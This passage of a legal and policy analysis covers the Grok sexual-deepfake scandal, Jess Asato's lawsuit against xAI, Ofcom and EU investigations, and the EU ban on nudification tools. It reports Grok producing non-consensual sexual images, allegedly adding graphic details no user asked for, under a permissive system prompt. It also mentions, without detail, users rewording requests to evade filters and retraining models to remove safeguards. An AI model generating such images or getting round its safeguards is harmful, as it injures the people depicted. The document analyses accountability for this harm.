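Jess Asato, a Labour MP, has taken a slower route that could determine who is to blame. She filed a claim against xAI at the High Court on 3 June, according to AP's *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026). She told AP that she wanted to establish that companies can be liable for the design of their AI systems. Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* describes the claim as probably the first of its kind in English law.

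Asato criticised Grok's sexualised images on 6 January. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that users began requesting similar images of her around 11 January. This was shortly after xAI limited @Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, and three days before X announced it had stopped the Grok account from putting real people into revealing clothes. One video, based on a television interview with her, showed a group of men assaulting her.

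She is suing for misuse of private information, a civil wrong under English law, and for breach of data protection law. For the first claim, she must show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the court then weighs her right to privacy against other rights, mainly freedom of expression. For the second, JURIST lists Articles 5, 6, 9, 21 and 25 of the UK GDPR, three of which are also in the Irish inquiry. Article 9 covers sensitive data, and Article 21 gives people a right to object to certain uses of their data.

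Her lawyers focus on Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives an AI model before a user types anything. They allege that xAI used the prompt to tell Grok it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and should "assume good intent". They also allege that xAI weakened earlier filters, and that the video contained details no user had requested, such as the men pulling up her clothing. If they can prove this last point, xAI will have difficulty attributing the whole video to its users.

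Asato wants damages and a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully. On 28 July she announced that she was also seeking a compliance order under section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets a court that has found a breach of someone's rights order a company to follow the law. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) and JURIST report that the order would require xAI to delete every copy of the images, stop training on her data and introduce "effective and permanent technical measures" against new images.

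Such an order would protect only her and could be awkward to carry out. xAI could block her name, but users could still upload her photo without naming her. It could also train Grok to recognise her face, but that would mean processing more of her personal data. Having Grok refuse to undress any real person would be simpler and would protect everyone else too.

### xAI's defence

xAI filed its defence on 29 October under a new name, SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, or SpaceXSI. Claims Journal reports that the company denies liability and says Asato is not entitled to the order. It says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the assault video.

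Other images remained available. The company argues that "reasonable and sensible persons" would see that these were AI-generated, fictitious and implausible, so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. Guernsey's commissioner proposed the same believability test for political fakes, and the company applies it to sexualised ones. The argument has some force against a claim about private information, since an obviously invented scene reveals no secret. But believability is a poor test for intimate pictures, and the company's argument would give people the least protection against the most outlandish ones.

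The argument is weaker against the data protection claim, which does not require a reasonable expectation of privacy. Asato needs to show that the images are information about an identifiable person, and an obviously fake picture can still be recognisably of her. She is probably wise to rely on both grounds.

On data protection, the company says that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". That is true of what users typed, but responsibility under the UK GDPR depends on who determines the purposes and means of using personal data. xAI chose the model, the filters and the system prompt, and decided that @Grok would publish its answers. In her response, Asato said the company had admitted rewriting users' requests to add "its own graphic details" and publishing the results from an account it controls. If she described the defence accurately, the company played a part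 in the content too. The Canadian regulator rejected a similar argument about users, and the Dutch judge did not have to decide it. The High Court will probably have to, unless the parties settle.

### What an open inquiry establishes

An authority opens an inquiry because it suspects a breach and has an idea which rules might apply. The Data Protection Commission wrote of the "apparent" creation of harmful images and said its inquiry would determine whether XIUC had complied with the GDPR. The ICO said it had not reached a view on whether there was enough evidence of an infringement. Asato therefore can't use either inquiry to prove her case, and a company with a similar tool can't treat either as a ruling on what it may do.

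The suspicion has a factual basis, because the companies did not deny to the Canadian regulator that sexualised deepfakes had appeared on their services. The open questions mostly concern legal responsibility. The British and Irish authorities still have to decide whether XIUC, or xAI in the British case, controlled the use of the photos, had a legal ground for it, and took adequate precautions.

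The Canadian findings may help the Irish authority with the Article 35 issue. If XIUC relied on X Corp.'s impact assessment, which was months late in covering Grok Imagine, the authority would have a strong case. But XIUC is a separate company and may have written its own assessment, which the authority can demand to see.

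## Online-safety investigations by Ofcom and the European Commission

Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, are also investigating X over the Grok images. They are not data protection authorities and did not sign the joint statement. Both opened their cases in January 2026, a few weeks before the ICO and the Irish authority did. Neither appears to have reached a decision by early December.

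Ofcom and the European Commission have to decide whether X had considered the risk that AI-generated pictures of real people would spread on its network, and whether it did enough about it. Unlike the data protection authorities, they do not have to decide whether anyone had a legal ground for using a person's photo. Consent still matters, but mainly because sharing a picture without it can be illegal.

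### Ofcom's case against X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation on 12 January. Ofcom's public case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), lists the duties that Ofcom set out to examine under the Online Safety Act 2023. The company had to assess the risk of illegal content on X and take proportionate measures against it. It also had similar duties to protect children from harmful content such as pornography, and had to give users an easy way to report both kinds of material.

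Illegal content includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, whether or not an AI model produced them. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that AI-generated content that users share on a social network falls under the same rules as content made by a person.

The Act requires platforms to take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering illegal images, to use systems that minimise how long the images stay up, and to remove them swiftly once the company knows about them. It does not require platforms to stop every illegal image, so evidence that illegal Grok images appeared on X is probably not enough to prove a breach. Ofcom would also have to show that XIUC's risk assessment or precautions were inadequate.

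XIUC can't easily argue that the rules were too new. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and the duties to protect children in July 2025, months before xAI added the "Edit Image" button. Sharing an AI-generated intimate image without consent was already a crime, but creating or requesting one of an adult became an offence only on 6 February 2026. That later date should matter little to Ofcom's case, which is about what people could encounter on X.

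### What Ofcom dropped in October

Ofcom narrowed the investigation on 14 October 2026, after nine months of gathering evidence. It had found that accounts could sometimes open pornographic posts without having passed X's age checks. XIUC changed its system immediately, and Ofcom decided to concentrate on illegal content so that it could finish the case in a "timely and efficient way".

Sexual images of children remain part of the case because they are illegal content. Ofcom set aside the question of whether children could see harmful material, including pornography, on X, along with the related duties on risk assessment and complaints. It made no findings on any of these duties and may return to them if new information emerges, so the October update does not establish that XIUC complied with them.

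The change probably did little to weaken the Grok case. Ofcom said that the fault in the age checks appeared only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation.

Ofcom has not yet accused XIUC of breaking the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe XIUC broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice setting out its evidence, and XIUC can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. Ofcom said in October it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year, but none had appeared on the case page by early December. A final decision in 2026 therefore looks very unlikely.

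Ofcom can fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The ICO's percentage cap is 4%. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, Ofcom can also ask a court to order advertisers or payment companies to stop serving a platform, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom (2026) said in a February update that blocking has a high legal bar and that it is unlikely to seek it routinely, given the effect on freedom of expression.

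### Why standalone Grok was out of reach

Ofcom's investigation covers X but not xAI, because the Online Safety Act regulates particular kinds of service and a chatbot does not always fit one of them.

The Act broadly covers search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users can encounter one another's content. A chatbot is not covered if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornographic content. Even when a chatbot is covered, much of what it produces may not be. Ofcom said that pictures made without an internet search are generally covered only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with other users of the chatbot.

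A man who wants a fake nude of a colleague could therefore make it in two ways, with different legal results. If he tags @Grok on X, the picture appears in a public thread and XIUC's duties apply. If he makes it in Grok's separate app and keeps it there, Ofcom cannot use the rules on illegal content against xAI. If he later posts it on X, XIUC has to deal with it, but xAI still has no duty under those rules for producing it.

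Ofcom did have one possible way to act against xAI. In February it was considering whether to investigate the company's compliance with the rules on age checks for pornography. Such a case could stop children from viewing sexual images in the app, but it would not protect the colleague, because an adult who had proved his age could still make a picture of her.

Reporting on the app suggests that the gap had practical consequences. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that a *Wired* investigation found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still accessible on Grok's website in June. Because other people could open these images, unlike those produced in a private chat, the finding might give Ofcom a stronger argument that at least part of the website falls under the Act.

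Data protection law applies more directly to the developer because it depends on how a company uses personal data, not on the kind of service it runs. The ICO could therefore open a case against xAI as well as XIUC, and the law also covers pictures that never leave the app. In *X marks the spot*, the law firm Macfarlanes called the ICO's investigation "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path" and the Online Safety Act "a messier picture".

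### Has Britain closed the gap?

Britain had not closed the gap by early December 2026, although ministers had promised in February to do so. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced on 16 February that the government would bring all AI chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. The government said it would "move fast". It had only promised an amendment when Macfarlanes wrote soon afterwards that the loophole had been "identified and addressed in weeks".

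The amendment gave ministers the power to impose duties on chatbots later but imposed none itself. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), published on 2 March, explains that regulations could extend the Act to AI services it does not yet cover, including services run from abroad, and give their providers duties similar to those of social networks and search engines. Ministers could exempt some types of service or set a threshold for others. Both houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

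The government said it needed this flexibility because it did not yet have the evidence to decide which duties would work. That is reasonable, since a rule about removing posts makes little sense for a private chat, and a useful rule for Grok would specify which requests it must refuse. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons also thought chatbots would probably need tailored rules, but warned that these would complicate an Act he already considered too prescriptive.

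The power became law in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received royal assent on 29 April. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) noted that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services. According to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a consultation on how to use the power opened on 8 December, more than seven months after royal assent, and will close on 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow in Parliament later that year. The consultation covers image, video and audio generators as well as chatbots.

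xAI could therefore release a new image editor in its app before those regulations take effect, and Ofcom would still be unable to require a risk assessment for illegal images that stay in the app. The ICO's powers would apply from the first day.

### Ofcom's September measures on intimate images

Ofcom has meanwhile made its expectations of other platforms more specific. In its *Statement* (2026) of 18 May, Ofcom decided to recommend that certain services use "hash matching" to detect intimate images shared without consent. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) told platforms to have hash matching in place by 30 September or prove that they curb the spread of these images by other, equally effective means.

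A hash is a digital fingerprint of a picture. If a woman finds a fake nude of herself, she can use StopNCII.org, the service Ofcom recommends, to create its hash on her phone. The hash goes into a database, but the picture does not leave her phone. When somebody uploads a picture to a participating platform, the platform calculates the picture's hash and compares it with those in the database. The method can also find similar versions of a picture. If there is a match, the platform still has to judge whether the image is illegal.

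Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes* points out that hash matching works best on pictures that someone has already identified. xAI's checks for known child sexual abuse material have the same limitation. The woman pictured also has to discover the picture before she can report it. Hash matching could have made the Grok images harder to repost, but only safeguards in Grok could have stopped it from making them.

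The deadline was also less strict than the news release suggested. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) allowed for services that were "taking steps to come into compliance shortly thereafter". The programme focuses on pornography sites and messaging services, where Ofcom believes the risk is particularly high.

By 26 October Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it did not name because of the nature of the sites. Several services were adopting StopNCII's system. Others had blocked visitors from the UK, which keeps British users from seeing the images but does little to help a British woman whose picture people elsewhere can still see.

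The Crime and Policing Act requires social networks and other services where users share content to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of receiving a report. Search services must stop showing it within the same period. Osborne Clarke says that if Ofcom orders a company to take a step such as removing an image, failing to comply is a criminal offence. Ofcom plans to consult by the end of 2026 on how its codes should reflect the new duty.

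The two-day deadline for removing a reported image is much easier to enforce than the joint statement's request that organisations respond "rapidly", because anyone who knows when an image was reported and removed can check whether the company complied. But two days is a long time for an image to stay in a public thread, and the deadline starts only when somebody reports it.

### The Commission's case on Grok

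The European Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning serious risks to the public that arise from how their services work. They must do this every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

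According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission's case covers the risks of adding Grok's features to X in the EU. These risks include the spread of illegal content, such as sexually explicit fakes and possible child sexual abuse material, as well as gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The Commission will also examine whether X sent it a special risk report before introducing the features.

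The last question should be the simplest, because it depends only on whether X sent an adequate report in time. It resembles the Irish authority's question about an impact assessment, but a GDPR assessment concerns the people whose data a company uses. A DSA assessment also has to consider how a feature might affect everyone who uses the platform, including people who see the pictures without appearing in them.

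According to IT-Online, the Commission sent X a request for information on 19 September 2025, before the scandal, with questions about antisemitic posts by @Grok earlier that year. The company therefore knew, three months before the "Edit Image" button appeared, that the Commission was interested in the risks of having Grok on X.

The case is formally about Grok's features within X, so it probably does not cover pictures that people make in the separate app and never post. Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's online-safety regulator, is helping the European Commission because XIUC is based in Ireland. A separate body, the Data Protection Commission, is running the Irish privacy inquiry.

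At this stage the Commission can demand information, carry out inspections, impose temporary measures, accept binding commitments from X or decide that X has broken the law, according to BABL AI's *EU Opens New Investigation into X Over Grok Deepfake Scandal*. Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role* reports that the Commission ordered X in January to keep documents about Grok until the end of 2026. That order will expire in a few weeks, while the case is still open, unless the Commission has extended it.

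The Commission does not appear to have published preliminary findings against X over Grok. In such findings, it would formally state for the first time that it believes X broke the law, and X could then inspect the file and reply in writing. In a final decision, the Commission could fine X up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Ten months without preliminary findings is not unusual. On 3 December, the European Commission announced its provisional view that Meta had failed to deal properly with scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026), more than two and a half years after opening the case in April 2024. At the same pace, X would not receive preliminary findings on Grok until the second half of 2028.

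The Meta case also concerns deepfakes and the same duty to assess risk. The Commission criticised Meta for not sufficiently assessing particular tactics, including advertisements with AI-generated likenesses of public figures. This is good evidence that the Commission will treat a superficial assessment as a breach in itself.

### Does the EU need new rules or better enforcement?

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) argues that the outcome will show whether the DSA works. She describes child sexual abuse material as the area "where the content’s illegality is least in doubt". If the Commission can't secure meaningful consequences here, she sees little hope for harder subjects such as disinformation and addictive design. She published the article on 3 December, the week the EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect,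 and asked whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has.

Her strongest evidence is the three annual risk reports X has published under the DSA, none of which mentions Grok as a possible risk. Their sections on protecting minors are mostly about age checks and children's access to the platform. In one report, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread as a "low risk item". xAI had made a similar mistake in the assessment it gave the Canadian regulator.

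Vergnolle argues that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a "related system" that X also has to assess, though X could argue that Grok is a separate xAI product. She seems clearly right about @Grok, which posts pictures in X's own threads. The separate app is a harder case, and she wants the Commission to define "related system" so that platforms can't decide for themselves.

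The case may be a less simple test than Vergnolle suggests. Sexual images of children are clearly illegal, but the Commission has to prove that X's assessment and precautions fell short of its duties, and X will probably contest that whatever the images show. A slow decision could therefore reflect either a careful investigation or a lack of will. Vergnolle is more worried about a lack of will, partly because the US administration is pressing the EU to weaken its enforcement of the DSA.

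The Commission does not appear to have answered her directly. Its closest statement came in January, when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called sexual deepfakes "a violent, unacceptable form of degradation". She said the investigation would determine whether X had met its legal obligations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the Commission also stressed that opening a case does not prejudge the result.

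The Commission's recent actions suggest that it sees room for both new rules and enforcement. It announced the Meta findings on the day Vergnolle's article appeared. A day earlier, Kommersant's *Apple и Google обязали представить отчеты о борьбе с дипфейк-порно в ЕС* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from Apple and Google about their measures against sexual deepfakes. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the DSA over matters such as deceptive design and advertising transparency. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply with EU rules. These actions are evidence against the idea that the Commission has stopped enforcing the law, though they do not show that it will act firmly on Grok.

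*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of women in the European Parliament, argues that the EU's existing rules would be too weak even if the Commission enforced them well. It objects that the rules take effect only after the harm, rely on victims to find and report the images, and set no fixed deadline for removal. The strongest duties also apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the harm the brief examined was on small sites, often based outside the EU.

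The DSA required X to consider the risks before it added the features, so the first objection does not quite fit Grok. The strongest duties also already apply to X because it is one of the largest platforms. For X, Vergnolle's demand for enforcement is more useful. But a small nudification site outside the EU has no annual risk report for the Commission to criticise, and a heavy fine on X would do little to stop such a site.

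## Laws banning nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned AI tools that make fake nudes of real people without their consent, however small the company behind them. The ban also covers tools that make child sexual abuse material. It was added to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which already prohibited a few practices such as social scoring. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still open to users in the EU.

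Members of the European Parliament began the push for a ban, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), and the Grok images drew the most public attention to the subject. Michael McNamara, one of the members responsible for the bill, said there "was perceived to be a lacuna in the law" (Euronews, 2026). The signatories of the joint statement had held that existing privacy law covered the images. The two views can both be correct, because privacy law governs what a company does with somebody's photo but did not expressly stop anyone from selling an undressing tool. Parliament approved the ban in June by 423 votes to 57, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

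### What the ban covers

The European Union added two points to Article 5 of the AI Act through a regulation signed on 8 July 2026. Each bans selling or supplying certain AI systems in the EU, putting them into service or using them.

Point (ba) applies to systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". It makes an exception for consent that is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit".

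Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material and has no exception for consent. It doesn't require an identifiable child, so it also covers wholly invented images. Data protection law doesn't cover such images, as Offlimits found in its Dutch case.

The details of the ban are in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Recitals are not binding, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban does not cover partly nude pictures that reveal none of these. A tool that only alters pictures to show people in ordinary bikinis is therefore probably still legal under the AI Act, although such pictures were a large part of the Grok scandal. Data protection law still applies to these pictures.

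"Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, so an image can qualify even if the scene around them is absurd. xAI's argument against Jess Asato, that the images of her were obviously fictitious, would therefore not help a company much under the ban if the woman in the picture looks real. Adding a label such as "AI-generated" probably wouldn't help either, because the label does not make her body look less real. The ban does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies, or edits that expose no more of the person, such as brightening an existing nude photo.

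### An app sold for undressing people

The ban applies most clearly to suppliers of websites that advertise that they can remove the clothes from any photo. It covers a system if its "intended purpose" is to make the prohibited material, even if the system has filters.

The recitals call for a way to reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown, which addresses the defence the operator might raise that the site is only for people who have agreed. A box ticked by the uploader doesn't show that the woman in the photo consented. A serious check would have to involve her, for example by asking her to confirm her identity and approve the edit. Few people would use a nudification site that contacted the person in the photo first, so a business that properly checked consent would probably be very small.

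### A general image generator with weak filters

A general tool is banned only if the prohibited images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works and users can get them without significant technical changes. The system must also lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the images and to correct observed or reported misuse.

Grok in December 2025 is a useful example, although the ban did not apply then. Many people could repeat the wording tricks that got past its filters, and xAI had foreseen sexual misuse. A company that launched the same product today would have trouble claiming that the result was unforeseeable, at least for images showing nudity rather than just swimwear.

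The dispute would then be about the safeguards. The recitals list measures including refusal training (teaching a model to turn down certain requests), filters on prompts and results, limits on use, and ways to report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. "Demonstrably" could be the most important word for xAI, which could not give the Canadian regulator figures for its separate app and website.

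### A generator with strong filters that a user defeated

If a user gets round a tool's filters, the company's responsibility depends on how he did it. The company should have prepared for users who reword a request until the tool complies, because the recitals include "reasonably foreseeable circumvention". But one success does not prove that the filters were inadequate, since the company only has to make such evasion sufficiently unlikely. Köver notes that people can also get round OpenAI's and Google's blocks. Once someone reports a workaround, the company has to take reasonable steps to fix it.

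If the user instead downloaded the model and retrained it to ignore its safeguards, the original developer would normally not be in breach. Köver explains that the altered system counts as a new one, and that the person who altered it is responsible for it.

Users may also breach the AI Act, which bans a "deployer" from using any system, even a well-protected one, to make the prohibited images. The Act's definition of a deployer, as adopted in 2024, leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so Stanciuc's claim that the ban covers anyone who uses an app this way is probably too broad. A man who uses an app at home to undress a colleague in a photo may therefore fall under his country's criminal law instead, while a business that does this for customers falls under the ban.

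### Smaller fines for smaller companies

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that the higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. That is a modest sum for a business whose whole purpose is illegal, so an order to withdraw the tool from the EU would matter more than the fine.

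### Who enforces the ban

The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities divide the work. The AI Office alone deals with AI systems built into the largest online platforms and with systems based on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. Grok inside X falls into the first category, and its separate app should fall into the second if the image model counts as general-purpose.

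The AI Office could therefore act on images made in Grok's separate app, which are probably outside the Commission's existing case against X under the Digital Services Act. But for AI inside a large platform, the recitals describe the platform's risk assessments under that law as the "first point of entry". The AI Office may well wait for the existing case to progress before opening its own case on the version of Grok inside X.

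The AI Office can inspect companies' offices, demand access to an AI system, accept binding promises and impose fines. If a national authority suspects a company that only the AI Office can pursue, the authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to answer.

National authorities deal with most other tools, which should include many dedicated nudification sites. Member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were late. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list had only eight of the 27 national contact points. By 17 June, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine states had named both types of authority that the AI Act requires, 12 had partly done so and six had named none.

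The position had improved by September. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) identified 41 market surveillance authorities, which enforce the ban, across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. That total includes bodies not yet on the Commission's lists, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier counts. There does not appear to be a full count for December.

Germany looks reasonably well prepared. Its Federal Network Agency took on the supervisory role in the summer and, according to Köver, received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. Ireland's AI office was only five months old when the ban began. Denmark had no national supervisor in early August, as B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported.

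The Austrian Green party said on 2 December that Austria still had no responsible authority (Grüne, 2026), but Cabas Arráiz lists the country's telecoms regulator, RTR, as the responsible authority. RTR may have been named to the role without having formal powers.

The European Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that has not named an authority, but that would not help an Austrian woman this month. She could go to court herself, because individuals can enforce the bans directly as well as complain to an authority. The Offlimits case suggests a lawsuit can be much faster than waiting for a regulator.

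### Do data protection authorities have a role?

Data protection authorities supervise the AI Act in some countries. The Netherlands has chosen its data protection authority for this role, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces the Act within EU institutions.

Elsewhere, data protection authorities are more likely to assist. Article 77 of the AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents from the national market surveillance authority if they need them for their own work. Data protection authorities should qualify, so one investigating an undressing app could ask for the company's technical file. This power may be less useful against Grok, because the AI Office can use the information it collects in its investigations only to enforce the Act.

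Data protection authorities can also act under existing data protection law. In October 2025 Italy's authority temporarily banned the nudification tool Clothoff from processing Italian users' data, according to MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025). Its order came 14 months before the EU ban began and required no new offence or regulator.

### The first day of the ban

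Alexios Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz tested the ten most visited nudification sites as the EU's ban took effect. Mantzarlis reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) that nine were accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October.

The researchers uploaded a photorealistic picture of a nonexistent woman to the ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six produced a free nude (five, according to the Austrian Greens' release). The sites mostly relied on checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), Shultz said the ban was so far "a recommendation, rather than a prohibition".

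The test is good evidence that the sites had no effective filter, but it can't show that any of them broke the rule on intimate images during the test, because that rule protects only identifiable people. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process photos, or letting testers use real photos that people have donated. For sites that openly advertise undressing, the advertising and a useless consent box may be enough evidence.

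It was also only the first day of the ban, and investigations take time. But the operators had known the date since the summer, and only one of the ten sites appeared to have gone offline. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that this site was governed by Estonian law. It is unclear whether it went offline because of the ban.

### The Commission's questions to Google, Apple and Meta

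The Commission began with companies that help people find the tools, sending requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on 2 December. It asked whether the services had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

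The Commission sent the requests for information under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act's ban is aimed at those who supply or use an AI system, and a search engine that links to a nudification site does neither. A request for information is an early step and doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach.

The Commission described app stores as "often the main way" people get nudification apps, but the evidence is mixed. In November 2025, Offlimits (2025) found no apps in Apple's or Google's stores aimed specifically at making nudes, but Google's first search results included pages that compared and promoted nudification websites. Indicator, the publication that Mantzarlis writes for, reported around the same time that nudification tools often had apps in both stores. These findings may differ partly because some apps present themselves as ordinary photo editors.

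The questions to Meta are better supported by evidence. Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudification tools on Facebook and Instagram in the autumn of 2025, and in December 2026 Mantzarlis still found ads for the platform behind one of the ten sites. Removing the ads would make new customers less likely to come across the sites, though it would not close them.

### Is the standard too vague?

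A developer could reasonably object that "reasonable and adequate" does not specify what it must build. The recitals help, but the state of the art changes, and "sufficiently reduce" has no numerical threshold. The Commission's published draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply with the ban before they can read the final version.

I expect the vagueness to matter most for general image tools, because the number of acceptable failures is irrelevant to a site designed to undress people. For a company like xAI, a flexible standard is probably still better than a fixed list of forbidden prompts, which users would get round as easily as they got round Grok's filters.

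### Can the EU reach offshore sites?

The ban applies to anyone who offers a nudification tool on the EU market, wherever they are based, but it is hard to collect a fine from an anonymous operator abroad.

The sites depend on large companies. According to the Grüne release, all ten used the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, eight let users log in with a Google account, and at least five accepted payment through services such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. If these companies withdrew, the sites would be slower and harder to pay for. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP, wants those that profit from the sites to be held responsible.

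The new ban does not clearly do that. Shultz and colleagues therefore recommend requiring app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. They would also make these companies liable for failing to prevent abuse, an idea they take from British law, and want search engines to drop every result for a site that authorities have seized. These measures seem more promising than larger fines, because a payment company has an office and a reputation to protect.

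### What about models anyone can run?

At least two of the ten sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so if an authority closes one site, somebody else can build another on the same model.

The Next Web makes a similar point about Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and small apps that run them. The research group AI Forensics found that only 3% of the Hugging Face apps it audited moderated their own output. A ban aimed at consumer products could leave the underlying model available.

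Köver reports that AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated systems, warned instead that making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. Lawmakers partly accepted this. The recitals make a model's release strategy a factor in which corrections are reasonable, and anyone who removes the safeguards is responsible for the altered system.

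The ban seems to divide responsibility fairly, but it doesn't stop a determined person who runs a model at home. It is more likely to work on casual users, who want a website that turns a photo into a nude within seconds. Casual users also made Grok's images so numerous, because they only had to tag an account.

### Britain's offences

Britain first targeted people who make the images. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create, or ask someone else to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consented. A man who uses a nudification tool on a colleague's photo can therefore commit a crime even if he never shares the result. The EU's ban probably leaves such cases to national law.

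The drawback is that the police have to know about the person who made the image. If it stays on his phone, nobody else will see it and report it, and the victim may never learn that it exists. A ban on the tool would not depend on the victim finding out.

Britain has been slower to ban nudification tools. Digital Watch reported that the Starmer government was legislating against them and planned guidance for internet providers on blocking sites that refuse to comply with the law. The Next Web later reported that Britain planned its own ban by the end of 2026. There is no sign that one had taken effect by early December. The bill that became the Crime and Policing Act included a separate offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse material.

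### Removal within 48 hours

Like Britain, the United States has set a 48-hour limit for removing a reported intimate image. The rule comes from the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers realistic AI-made images as well as real ones. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. They have had to comply since May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule.

The EU has no equivalent, and Shultz and colleagues note that the package containing the nudification ban did not add one. The ban should prevent some images from being made, but it sets no deadline for platforms to remove images that already exist. Henna Virkkunen rightly said that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough", but victims of images that the ban fails to prevent still need them removed quickly.

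### Italy and Canada

Two other countries whose data protection authorities signed the joint statement have focused on people who share deepfakes. Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October 2025, sets a prison sentence of one to five years for spreading harmful AI-made images of someone without their consent, if the images could mislead people about whether they are genuine. The law might therefore not cover a fake nude that everyone recognises as fake, even though the tool that made it could still fall under the EU ban.

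Canada's Bill C-16, which Philippe Dufresne welcomed in June, would extend the offence of sharing intimate images without consent to cover sexual deepfakes. The bill would give police a clearer case against a user who posts such an image, but would not let Dufresne order a company to change its tool.

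## Independent measurements of sexualised AI images

Outside researchers have made reasonably good estimates, ranging from 1.8 million to 3 million, of how many sexualised images Grok posted on X around New Year 2026. The share of such images had fallen sharply by 13–14 January, almost six weeks before the joint statement, and nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement since. The counts therefore can't show that the joint statement had any effect, and they are only weak evidence about the effect of earlier pressure from regulators.

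### The estimate of 3 million

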